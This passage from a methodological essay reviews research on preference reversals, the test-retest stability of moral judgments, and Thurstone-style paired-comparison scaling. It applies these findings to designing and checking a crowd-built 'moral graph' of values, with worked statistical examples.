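The effect persisted when people played for real money. Fourteen students made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Eleven of them still reversed at least some of their preferences. The experimenters told them that someone could exploit this. That person could sell them the riskier bet at their own price, swap it for the safer bet they preferred, buy that one back for less, and start again. Nine of the eleven eventually changed some answers, three of them only after hearing this explanation,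 and two refused to change any.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to make the effect disappear. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and participants' distrust of psychologists, and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. Students who received a flat fee reversed 56% of their choices of the safer bet, compared with 70% for students who played for real money.

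A reversal can arise because people's choices are intransitive, meaning that they form a circle, or because people choose consistently but set prices that don't match their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by adding a third option, a sum of cash between the two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. The researchers also ask this person to choose between each bet and $4. If the person prefers the riskier bet to the $4, and the $4 to the safer bet, the choices form a circle. If the person takes the $4 instead of the riskier bet, the price of $5 was too high.

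Only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. Overpricing of the riskier bet explained 65.5%, underpricing of the safer bet 6.1%, and a combination of the two 18.4%. So most reversals arose when people turned a preference into a price. If ratings and comparisons of moral stances disagree, the comparisons themselves may still be coherent.

### Features that count only side by side

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students saw the bets together when choosing and one at a time when pricing, so two things changed at once. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, treat these as different causes: the kind of answer people give, such as a choice, a price or a rating, and whether they see the options side by side (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). The second can reverse a ranking even when the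 kind of answer stays the same.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language the students didn't know. One candidate had written 70 programs in it and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with high grades.

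This happens because features differ in evaluability, which is how easily someone can tell whether a value is good without a comparison. Students knew what a 4.9 at their own university meant, but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. On a four-point scale of how clear an idea they had, grades scored 3.7 and experience 2.1. Seeing 70 next to 10 made the difference in experience obvious, so experience carried more weight.

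Values cards may well have features of both kinds. A parent can easily like the idea of noticing when a child's eyes light up without seeing any other card. But the parent may notice that the curiosity card is no help with dull but necessary homework only after reading the discipline card beside it.

### Reversals in moral judgment

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023), in *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, tested whether moral judgments also depend on the format. In each of six pairs of scenarios, one person kills someone through direct and gruesome violence to save 100 others, and another kills someone indirectly to save five. The 305 participants rated how right or wrong the killings were, with higher scores meaning more right. Among participants who saw only one kind of scenario, the indirect killings averaged 1.32 and the direct killings 0.13.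 Among those who saw both on one page, the indirect killings averaged 0.50 and the direct killings 0.59.

The preference for indirect killing clearly disappeared, but a lead of 0.09 for direct killing is tiny when individual ratings had a standard deviation of almost 3. On its own, this experiment is better evidence that the preference disappeared than that it reversed. *Moral preference reversals* (2024), the group's journal article, makes a reversal more believable because it reports the effect in three experiments, including one in which the same people judged in both formats.

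The kind of answer also mattered when participants had to supply a number. Landy and colleagues asked some participants to fill in the number of lives that would make the two killings equally right, a task known as matching. Their answers implied that direct killing to save 100 was the more moral action in 92% of pairs, compared with 60% when people chose between the two. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found a similar pattern for cancer programmes that either saved more patients or spared them a painful symptom. The programme that saved more patients came out ahead in 85% of pairs with matching, 57% with choosing, and 62% when participants rated the two programmes side by side. The difference between choosing and rating was not statistically significant, and the study was large enough to make a big difference unlikely. This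 is mildly reassuring for a moral graph, because it suggests that replacing a choice with a pair of ratings may matter less than hiding one of the cards.

In other moral experiments, too, people judged differently when they saw the options together. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, found that people who judged one case alone were more lenient towards someone who had caused harm through another person than towards someone who had caused it directly, but people who compared the two cases were not. In Erlandsson's *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (2021), which covers ten studies with 9,187 participants, the number of lives an aid project would save influenced ratings much more when people saw two projects together than when they saw one alone.

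*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues, 2017) suggests that comparison does not simply make people care more about outcomes, as the results above could imply. When people judged the Switch and Drop cases separately, most approved of diverting the vehicle and disapproved of dropping the victim. When they judged the two cases together, they tended to treat them alike, but some approved of both actions and others rejected both. Joint evaluation made individuals more consistent and may have made the group more divided. A moral graph could therefore lose an arrow because seeing two cards together pushed participants towards opposite principles.

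### Does comparison make people more consistent?

*Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference study with 1,313 participants, tested whether people correct their own inconsistencies. Participants rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers had designed the cases in each pair to be morally equivalent, so any difference between the two ratings counted as an inconsistency. Each person's score was the sum of these differences, from 0 to 25, and the average at the start was 5.16.

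Everyone then rated the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens as before, and a second group saw each pair on one screen. A third group also saw each pair on one screen, after the researchers had shown them their first answers and asked whether these were consistent. Inconsistency fell by an average of 23% with separate screens, 38% with one screen and 48% with one screen and the prompt. The difference between separate screens and one screen was statistically significant, but the further reduction with the prompt was not (*p* = 0.069). People completely removed about the same share of inconsistencies with the prompt (51%) as without it (52%).

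More than half of the 38% reduction may come from having a second try, since people improved by 23% without seeing the cases together. The study also had a standard for identifying mistakes, because different ratings of two equivalent cases must be a mistake. Organisers of a moral graph lack such a standard. Nobody knows in advance how curiosity and discipline should compare, so greater consistency in comparing them wouldn't show that people had got the order right.

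### Is there an order to find?

One explanation for these reversals is that people often have no ranking in mind until someone asks for one. They form a preference from whatever the question makes easy to notice, so a different question leads them to a different preference. Landy and colleagues conclude that this is true of moral judgments at least some of the time. If it is also true of judgments about wisdom, there may be no ranking independent of format for organisers to discover. An arrow would then record what people conclude when they see two particular cards and a story, and the organisers would have to justify that format on other grounds.

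Klingefjord and colleagues could accept much of this, because they want participants to learn during the process and not just report what they already thought. Construction becomes a problem for them if two equally reasonable formats lead people to opposite conclusions. The experiments don't show that this happens with every pair. Researchers usually find reversals by building options that trade one feature against another, and a stance that people find better in every respect should come out ahead in any format.

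The other response is that organisers should trust comparisons more than single ratings, because comparison corrects mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one set of dishes, those shown 24 intact pieces valued their set more highly than those shown the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. That is a plain error, because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more.

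Joint evaluation also suits "wiser" judgments because the trial defines "wiser" by whether one stance makes another unnecessary. Someone who has never seen the discipline card can't say whether curiosity makes discipline unnecessary. A single rating measures how wise a stance seems, which is related but different, so a disagreement between the two formats isn't necessarily evidence against the comparison.

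But comparison can also give a feature too much weight. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) repeats an example collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People tend to value the second more when they see the candidates separately and the first more when they see them together. It isn't obvious which group is mistaken, because comparison puts the numbers of jobs in proportion but may also distract people from character. The extra weekly drink in the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues may likewise have counted for too much.

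There is good reason to trust comparison when it reveals something that clearly matters and that people could not have judged from one option alone, as with the dishes. There is less reason to trust it when it only draws attention to a difference in tone or length. Organisers need to know which has happened, but they can't tell from the votes alone.

### Running the test

Organisers can check for reversals by assigning participants at random to two groups. Each person in the first group sees one card for a given context and rates how wise it would be to follow it there, from 1 to 7. They should not see competing cards in turn, because people remember the earlier card and compare. In a trial with three scenarios, each person could rate one card per scenario. The second group sees pairs of cards in the same context and says which stance is wiser. Neither group should read a story, or the test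 will mix the effect of the story with that of the format.

Suppose 100 people rate each of five stances on its own, and 100 people vote on each of the ten possible pairs. The figures below are invented.

| Stance | Average rating alone | Rank alone | Share of votes won in comparisons | Rank in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 1 | 59% | 2 |
| B | 5.4 | 2 | 63% | 1 |
| C | 5.0 | 3 | 43% | 4 |
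| D | 4.4 | 4 | 54% | 3 |
| E | 4.0 | 5 | 31% | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a stance's two ranks and *n* is the number of stances. Here four stances move by one place, so Σ*d*² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That looks like good agreement, but the correlation can't show whether any particular arrow is safe. A and B have swapped places, and so have C and D, and each swap lowers ρ by the same amount.

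To tell a real reversal from sampling noise, we need to look at the gap between the two stances' average ratings in each format. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, that gap has a 95% margin of error of about 0.42.

Stance A leads stance B by 0.2 in the ratings (confidence interval −0.2 to 0.6), but when people compared the two directly, 54% chose B (44% to 64%). Neither format shows a clear leader, so the change in order could easily be noise. Stance C leads stance D by 0.6 in the ratings (0.2 to 1.0), but 66% chose D in the comparison (57% to 75%). Here each format has a clear leader and the leaders differ, which is good evidence of a real reversal.

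With this rule, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2.5% for each pair. The risk is highest when a pair has a large gap in one format and no true gap in the other, because chance alone can then produce an apparent gap in the wrong direction. Across a hundred pairs, there could still be two or three false alarms, so organisers should repeat the test with new participants for any pair that seems to reverse.

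The group that rates cards one at a time and the group that chooses between two cards differ both in what they see and in how they answer. A third group that rates the two cards side by side would separate these causes. If its ratings agree with the choices, the difference came from seeing both cards, and if they agree with the single-card ratings, it came from having to choose.

A third group also allows a direct test that Hsee used for his programmers. It asks whether the gap between two ratings changes when people see both options:

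*t* = (*G*ⱼ − *G*ₛ) / √(*s*ⱼ²/*n*ⱼ + *s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

*G*ⱼ is the average gap when people rate both cards side by side, and *G*ₛ is the gap when separate groups rate them. *s*ⱼ is the standard deviation of the individual gaps in the side-by-side group, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the ratings in the two separate groups, and each *n* is the size of a group. If C averages 4.6 and D averages 5.0 when separate groups rate them, and all the standard deviations are 1.5, then *t* = (−0.4 − 0.6)/0.26 ≈ −3.8. Anything beyond about ±2 is statistically significant.

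This result shows that the gap changed, but not that it changed sign. If the third group had rated C and D equally, *t* would still be about −2.3. Organisers should therefore also check that each gap is clearly different from zero. Hsee's own results don't fully pass this check, because the experienced programmer's lead in joint evaluation was not significant (*p* = 0.1).

After confirming a reversal, organisers can try to find out whether comparison corrected a mistake. Hsee and colleagues argue that people judge an unfamiliar test score differently if they know the average or the range. Similarly, organisers could give new single raters some background on what parents in this situation face, without showing them the competing card. If D now rates above C, the comparison probably supplied information that the first raters lacked, and an arrow from C to D is reasonable. If C stays ahead,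 the reason for the reversal remains unknown, and organisers should leave the arrow out or mark it as dependent on the format.

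## Asking the same people again

The tests so far compare different groups of people. They can show that a crowd's leaning reverses between formats, but not whether any one participant would give the same answer twice. Suppose a participant says in March that the narrator became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, and says in April that she did not. If the participant spent the weeks in between with a bored child and learned something, the April answer is probably better. If nothing relevant happened, it is hard to say what the participant thinks, and organisers who asked only in March would not know that the answer was unstable.

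Researchers have asked the same people the same moral questions more than once, mostly about kidney patients and trolley problems. Nobody seems to have done this for judgments of which moral stance is wiser.

### Designing a repeat test

Organisers should repeat some pairs on which nearly everyone agrees and some on which people are divided. Changed answers to the easy pairs show how often participants slip or stop paying attention, while those to the divided pairs show how firmly people hold a view when the question is hard. Organisers shouldn't pick the divided pairs using the votes they are about to check, because some pairs look evenly split by chance. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) chose six pairs of kidney patients from 17 candidates after a separate pilot with 67 people.

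Participants asked again after five minutes may remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, but over two years their answers may change because their lives have, for example if they have become parents. A week seems long enough to catch most of the instability. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that 14% of ratings of trolley-type dilemmas crossed from one side of the scale to the other after about a week. In another group's data on general moral statements, 13% to 20% of ratings crossed over after two and a half years, depending on the topic. The questions and people differed, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that waiting much longer would reveal much more instability.

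Organisers can hide the repetition by swapping the two cards, shuffling the items on each list and putting other comparisons in between. Swapping the cards also exposes anyone who always chooses the one on the left, since that person will appear to change sides. But a values card is harder to disguise than a patient described by a row of numbers, because people soon forget the numbers but may well remember a card called "Igniting Curiosity" and a story about astronomy.

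One way to address this is to give half the participants the same story again and the other half a new story with the same direction of change. If answers are stable only with the old story, participants were probably remembering it or judging the story more than the stances. Stable answers with both stories still don't rule out persuasion, because the chatbot's influence in the experiment by Teng and colleagues lasted at least two weeks.

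Pairs are worth repeating both within a session and between sessions. Within a session, a participant has the same mood and information, so a changed answer usually means a lapse of attention or a very close call. Over a week, everything else can vary too, and participants may change their minds after reflection. If 20% of repeated answers disagree within a session and 24% disagree a week apart, most of the instability is momentary, and the week has added only four percentage points. If the figures are 5% and 24%, either participants remembered their answers within the session or something changed during the week, and organisers would need to find out which.

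Each person in the trial made only three comparisons, which leaves little room to repeat any. If 200 people each judged ten pairs and repeated four of them a week later, the 800 repeated answers would give the overall rate of agreement to within about 3 percentage points, or slightly worse because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If those repeats covered 20 different pairs, each pair would have only 40 repeated answers, and the margin of error for its rate of agreement would be about 13 points.

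### Choosing between kidney patients for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, came closest to a full test of this kind. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and there were up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their second and larger study, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and weight. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients swapped at random and the features in a new order.

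The researchers measured response stability, the share of a person's repeated answers to one comparison that match their most frequent answer. Someone who chooses the same patient 16 times out of 20 has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible value is 50%.

On the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6%. On the three controversial pairs, it was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years and work twice as many hours, but had no dependents and had waited three years. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

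People varied widely in how consistent they were. Between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer to a given controversial pair, and three or four were close to choosing at random. Only five of the 52 participants in the analysis never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. The researchers had recruited 82 people and left out those who gave fewer than half the answers. People who keep going through hundreds of these choices may be more careful than average, so the figures could slightly overstate how consistent people are.

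Carelessness doesn't explain the changes very well. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests they were hesitating rather than rushing. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

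The more likely explanation is that people find some choices nearly even. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and used those weights to estimate how far apart the two patients were for that person. On the controversial pairs, choices were more stable when the patients were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). The researchers estimated the weights partly from the repeated choices, which could exaggerate the link. But Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights only from other choices and also found that people were less stable on pairs that were close for them.

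Using the same data, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each participant's choices in each session, then checked how often the models agreed about new pairs of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73.4%, a surprisingly small gap. However, 60 choices are not many to learn from, and when the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, the models from different sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time. So a good part of the apparent inconsistency came from the modelling.

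Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight features per patient and sessions about 45 hours apart. Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice in 6% to 20% of their answers to a repeated pair. They changed their answers more often when a pair involved more trade-offs between the patients.

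They also measured how this instability affects models trained on the answers. They split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and on the stability of the models fitted to each session, then compared the 147 people who were high on both with the 153 who were low on both. A neural network trained on one person's choices mispredicted that person's new choices 16 percentage points more often in the unstable group. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model, when it was trained on everyone's choices together, although it made more errors in every group.

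Part of this difference is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual choice 20% of the time at random, a model that always predicts the usual choice is wrong 20% of the time, and no model can do better. So a high error rate doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned the wrong values. However, for the unstable group, models trained on one session usually became less accurate as the sessions went on, which random noise alone would not cause.

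### Rating the same dilemmas three times

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used dilemmas in which someone must sacrifice one person to save others. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a sixth. Participants, nearly all of them British, rated six such acts from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated them again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the repetition less obvious. Of the 288 people whose first two sets of ratings were compared, 241 also gave usable answers in a third round after another week.

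The average correlation between people's ratings in the first and second rounds was 0.66, and between the second and third rounds it was 0.74. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings in one round perfectly predicted ratings in the next, and 0 would mean that they didn't predict them at all.

The correlation does not show how many people changed sides. About half the ratings changed in the first week, and 14% crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's earlier judgment. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. About another 5% of ratings moved onto the midpoint, and about as many moved off it. Reversals were least common in the case of a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to use the organs (8%) and most common in the case of a visitor to a chemical plant who diverts poisonous gas from five workers to one (20%). In the second week, 12% of ratings reversed.

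In the first week, 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six ratings, so a few unreliable people could not have produced this pattern. Trolley-type dilemmas also don't seem unusually unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared them with questionnaires about general moral principles, for which other researchers had reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 between answers given about a month apart.

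### Why summary scores are steadier

To compare people, psychologists often combine each person's answers to many dilemmas into a summary score. The review *To kill or not to kill* describes one set of dilemmas for such scores. Researchers expanded the set from 24 items to 48 to make it more suitable for studying differences between people.

A summary score should be steadier than a single answer. Each answer reflects both a lasting disposition and whatever swayed the person at that moment. Averaging many answers partly cancels out the momentary influences but keeps the disposition. If those influences are independent from one answer to the next, the random error in an average of 24 answers is about a fifth of the error in one answer (1/√24 ≈ 0.20).

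Averaging only a few answers per person can bring little gain. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues that averaged five yes-or-no answers per person and also found a correlation of 0.66, no higher than their own figure for single dilemmas. A yes or no contains less information than a rating from 1 to 7, which may have offset the benefit of averaging.

An average can also be stable when the individual answers are not. Someone who approves of diverting the shark and condemns diverting the gas, and then reverses both judgments a week later, may have the same average both times. That is fine for a psychologist who wants to know how willing this person is to accept sacrifices in general. But an arrow in a moral graph depends on answers to one comparison, so organisers should judge it by the stability of those answers. They can average over many people instead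 of many questions, and how much that helps depends on the number of judges.

### What a stability of 86% means

A response stability of 86% sounds high, but it measures agreement with a person's usual answer, which an organiser who asks once doesn't know. Two answers from the same person agree if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one. If the answers vary independently and *s* is the stability, the chance of agreement is

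*a* = *s*² + (1 − *s*)²

With *s* = 0.86, this is 0.740 + 0.020, or about 76%. So nearly one answer in four would be different the next time.

This calculation assumes that everyone is equally stable. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, the standard deviation between people was about 14 percentage points. Allowing for that raises the agreement to about 80%, because people who never change their answers raise the average by more than people who waver lower it.

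Stability also looks higher with fewer repeats, because researchers use the same answers to work out a person's usual answer and to measure how often the person gives it. Someone who answers by flipping a coin will have an average stability of 59% over 20 answers, 66% over six and 75% over two. Organisers who ask only twice should therefore report how often the two answers agree, since any two coin-flip answers agree 50% of the time, however many are collected.

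Noise of this kind makes a majority look smaller. Suppose 70% of people usually say curiosity is wiser, and everyone has a stability of 86%. Curiosity gets 86% of its supporters' votes and 14% of the others' votes, so its share is 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14 ≈ 64%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of stability. Its last column gives the chance that discipline leads in a sample of 15 votes, which is the highest average per arrow that the trial could have had.

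| Stability | Two answers agree | Apparent size of a true 70% majority | Chance that the wrong stance leads among 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 70% | 5% |
| 94% | 89% | 68% | 8% |
| 86% | 76% | 64% | 12% |
| 80% | 68% | 62% | 17% |

In a large enough sample, this noise pulls the vote towards 50% but never past it. One patient received 52.9% of the choices, and correcting for equal noise on both sides would raise that share to about 54%. Boerstler and colleagues are therefore a little too worried that the instability makes it difficult to be certain this patient is the crowd's choice. The better reason for doubt is that a lead this small among 52 people could easily be due to chance.

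The reassurance fails if one side is much less certain than the other. Suppose that 55% lean towards curiosity but say so only 80% of the time, while the 45% who favour discipline say so 98% of the time. Curiosity then gets only 45% of the votes. This result isn't obviously wrong, since it gives more weight to people with firm views, but the organisers should know that it has happened.

A bias that everyone shares is more dangerous. Suppose that 55% would favour discipline after hearing both sides, but a charming story persuades a fifth of that group to choose curiosity. Curiosity then wins 56% to 44%. If the organisers ask again with the same story, they may get the same result and very stable answers. Only a change to the question, such as reversing the story, can reveal the problem.

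Political scientists have a similar difficulty with conjoint surveys, in which people choose between invented candidates or policies that differ in several features at once. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent studies and closely reproduced the published results, but found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random and that this biases the estimates. King (2025), a co-author, recommended in a lecture on the work adding one repeated question to any such survey. The evidence came from at least 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents.

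A single repeat is enough because the formula for agreement also works backwards. If *a* is the share of repeated answers that agree and *v* is the share of votes for a stance, the estimated true share is

*m* = 0.5 + (*v* − 0.5) / √(2*a* − 1)

With *a* = 0.76 and *v* = 0.644, this gives back 70%. The correction assumes that everyone is equally noisy, and it widens the margin of error by about 40% in this example. It also doesn't remove any shared bias.

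One study measured how often people repeat their choices about everyday values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed 47 Americans more than a hundred situations adapted from requests for advice on Reddit, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. Five situations appeared twice, with the actions in a new order, and participants chose the same action 69.4% of the time. Random choice would produce 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The result is 59% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, almost the same as 80% agreement on choices between two kidney patients. Participants answered questions for about two hours, so fatigue may have lowered the repeat rate.

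### Telling a change of mind from noise

Moral Graph Elicitation is supposed to help people learn, so its organisers can't treat every changed answer as an error. A participant who never changed an answer would be perfectly reliable, but might have learned nothing from other people's cards. Keswani and colleagues ask whether developers should align an AI system with a person's earlier preference, the later one or neither. The later answer seems the right choice if the person really changed their mind. If the change is noise, neither answer is better and organisers should average the two.

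Asking three times helps to separate noise from lasting changes of mind. Suppose a participant who usually says curiosity gives one stray answer in three rounds, and that answer is equally likely to come in any round. If it comes first, the participant changes between rounds one and two and then stays with the new answer. If it comes second, the participant changes and then goes back. So if all changes are noise, about half the people who change between the first two rounds should go back in the third. If they have changed their minds for good, hardly any should.

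Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people who had reversed a rating in the first week had about five times the odds of reversing it again in the second. They concluded that the changes did not generally persist, which is a little too strong. Since 12% of ratings reversed overall, a rough estimate is that about a third of the earlier reversals were undone a week later. Pure noise would have undone half, so some of the changes probably lasted.

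Rehren's earlier analysis of the same data gives a similar result. The more a rating rose from one round to the next, the more it tended to fall in the round after, with a slope of −0.39. Lasting changes would give a slope of 0, while pure noise would give −0.5, because half the variation in each shift comes from the middle rating, which both shifts share. The observed slope therefore implies that noise made up nearly four-fifths of the variation in the shifts. For the general moral statements, which people rated three times over about three and a half years, the slope was −0.32, so noise made up somewhat less, which makes sense because people have more time to change their minds over years than over weeks.

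The direction of the changes also helps show whether they are noise. Noise should move as many people from discipline to curiosity as from curiosity to discipline, even if most of the crowd favours curiosity. If 40 of 200 participants change their answer, we would expect about 20 in each direction. A split as uneven as 29 to 11 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* (Bollich, Hill and colleagues) found a shared shift among students tested in their first and last years of college. The students largely kept their positions relative to one another, but as a group they became more willing to help a friend at the expense of society's rules.

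If people's answers shift in the same direction when they are asked again, something has influenced them, but it might have been persuasion or a news story. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports an experiment in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms. The experimenters didn't control which reasons people thought about, so even this experiment doesn't show what kind of reasoning caused the shift.

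Noise should cause as many changes after a two-day gap between sessions as after an eight-day gap, whereas real changes should accumulate. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed slightly less as the gap grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). They also found that the people with the most stable answers came to rely more heavily on the features that mattered most to them. These people may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show which, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

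Asking for reasons is sensible, but people may not report them accurately. In the trolley study, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These participants accounted for only 19% of the reversals in the first week, and some of them had not changed any rating. A stronger test would be to give a random half of the participants a good argument against their first answer, then check whether they change their answers more often than the rest and whether the changes last.

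In a moral graph, a lasting change that a participant can explain is evidence for an arrow. A participant who moves from discipline to curiosity between rounds, can explain why and doesn't go back has made the step that the arrow is meant to represent. If as many participants move from curiosity to discipline and stay there, the crowd's experience doesn't support an arrow in either direction.

### From patients and trolleys to stances

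Judgments of wisdom may well be less stable than choices between patients. Years of life and time on a waiting list are clear quantities, but someone comparing two values cards has to interpret several sentences and decide what "wiser" means, and may do either differently the next time. Participants in the kidney studies also had hundreds of choices in which to settle on an approach, while the trial's participants had only three attempts.

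There are also reasons to expect more stability. The kidney and trolley researchers deliberately included hard cases, whereas the trial's organisers used a favourable selection of pairs and found few disputes about direction. In the kidney studies, people were most stable on the pairs where they agreed with one another. But a one-way story can itself create agreement, so the trial's low rate of dispute is weaker evidence of stability than it would be in a neutral comparison.

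General moral statements are perhaps the closest match to a values card, since both describe something to uphold rather than a particular emergency. Between 10% and 20% of the ratings of such statements changed sides over a year or more, which is close to the rate for trolley problems after a week. For pairs of stances that divide people, a cautious plan would assume that someone asked twice gives the same answer 75% to 80% of the time. It would assume much higher agreement for pairs where most people favor the same stance.

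Organisers could replace that guess with a measurement fairly easily. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited their participants through Prolific, the panel the trial used, and 356 of the 461 came back after a week for a payment of one dollar.

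## Turning the judgments into a scale

Under the trial's majority rule, votes of 30 to 10 and 22 to 18 would produce the same arrow. A scale keeps the difference by giving each stance a number, called its strength. The gap between two strengths predicts how often people will choose one stance over the other. A scale also lets organisers estimate the result for pairs that nobody compared, which is useful when 85 stances form 3,570 pairs. But software will fit strengths to almost any set of votes, so organisers have to check whether the strengths describe the votes well.

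### Impressions that vary

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory behind such scales in the 1920s. He assumed that the same thing doesn't make the same impression on a person every time. Forgery may seem a little worse than usual on one occasion and a little less bad on another. The impressions of each item form a bell curve around an average, and when someone compares two items, the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment wins. If the two averages are far apart, the curves barely overlap and the same item nearly always wins. This is Thurstone's law of comparative judgment:

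*P*(1 beats 2) = Φ((*S*₁ − *S*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₂))

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the average impressions, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their spreads, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The votes cannot determine this many unknowns, so most researchers use the simplest version, known as Case V. It assumes that every item has the same spread and every pair the same correlation. The square root is then a constant, which can serve as the unit of the scale:

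*P*(1 beats 2) = Φ(*S*₁ − *S*₂)

If 90% of people judge crime A worse than crime B, and 55% judge B worse than crime C, the gap between A and B is 1.28 units and the gap between B and C is 0.13. The first gap is about ten times as large as the second.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, uses a different curve:

*P*(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*u*₁ − *u*₂))

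Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the strengths. The log-odds of a win are simply the gap between them.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) treats Case V and Bradley-Terry as members of one family that differ only in the shape of the noise. They use different units, so a gap of 1 means an 84% chance of winning in Case V and a 73% chance in Bradley-Terry. Apart from the units, they are hard to tell apart unless comparisons are very lopsided. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C should beat A about once in 82 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 193 under Case V. No one is likely to collect enough votes on moral stances to see that difference. Bradley-Terry is more common today largely because the arithmetic is easier, and any statistics program can fit it as a logistic regression.

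### A scale of offences

Thurstone built the first scale of moral judgments of this kind in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 pairs of 19 offences, which ranged from vagrancy and libel to kidnapping and homicide, and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each pair. Students who found two offences equally serious had to guess. He pointed out that the scale would show how serious the students thought the offences were, and that they might be quite wrong by some other standard. Likewise, a scale of wisdom would show which moral stances people think are wiser, and they might be wrong.

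Vagrancy came out as the least serious offence and rape as the most serious. All four sex offences ranked above every property offence. To check the scale, Thurstone used it to predict what percentage of students would choose each offence in a pair as the worse one. For example, he predicted that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had done so. Some other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

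This check is a little too easy to pass, because he had reused the same votes to estimate a separate spread for each offence. Seduction and forgery are 0.71 units apart on his scale, so Case V alone would have predicted 76%. The simplification may have little effect on the order of the offences, but it does change the predicted percentages.

A scale can reverse the order that a direct vote gives to a pair. When students compared homicide with rape, 56% called homicide worse, yet rape ranked higher on the scale because it scored higher against the other offences. Thurstone suggested that the data might be unreliable. With 266 voters, 56% is about two standard errors from an even split, so chance is a possible but not very convincing explanation. In a moral graph, the arrow would point to homicide. Organisers who use both a graph and a scale should decide in advance which one counts when the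 two conflict.

Some offenses changed position considerably when other researchers repeated the study. The psychologist Clyde Coombs did so in the 1960s, and Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 college students about 70 years after the original. In both studies vagrancy was still at the bottom, but homicide had replaced rape at the top. In Stone's study, bootlegging had fallen furthest from its original position, which is not surprising, because Thurstone's students were living under Prohibition. Seduction had also dropped.

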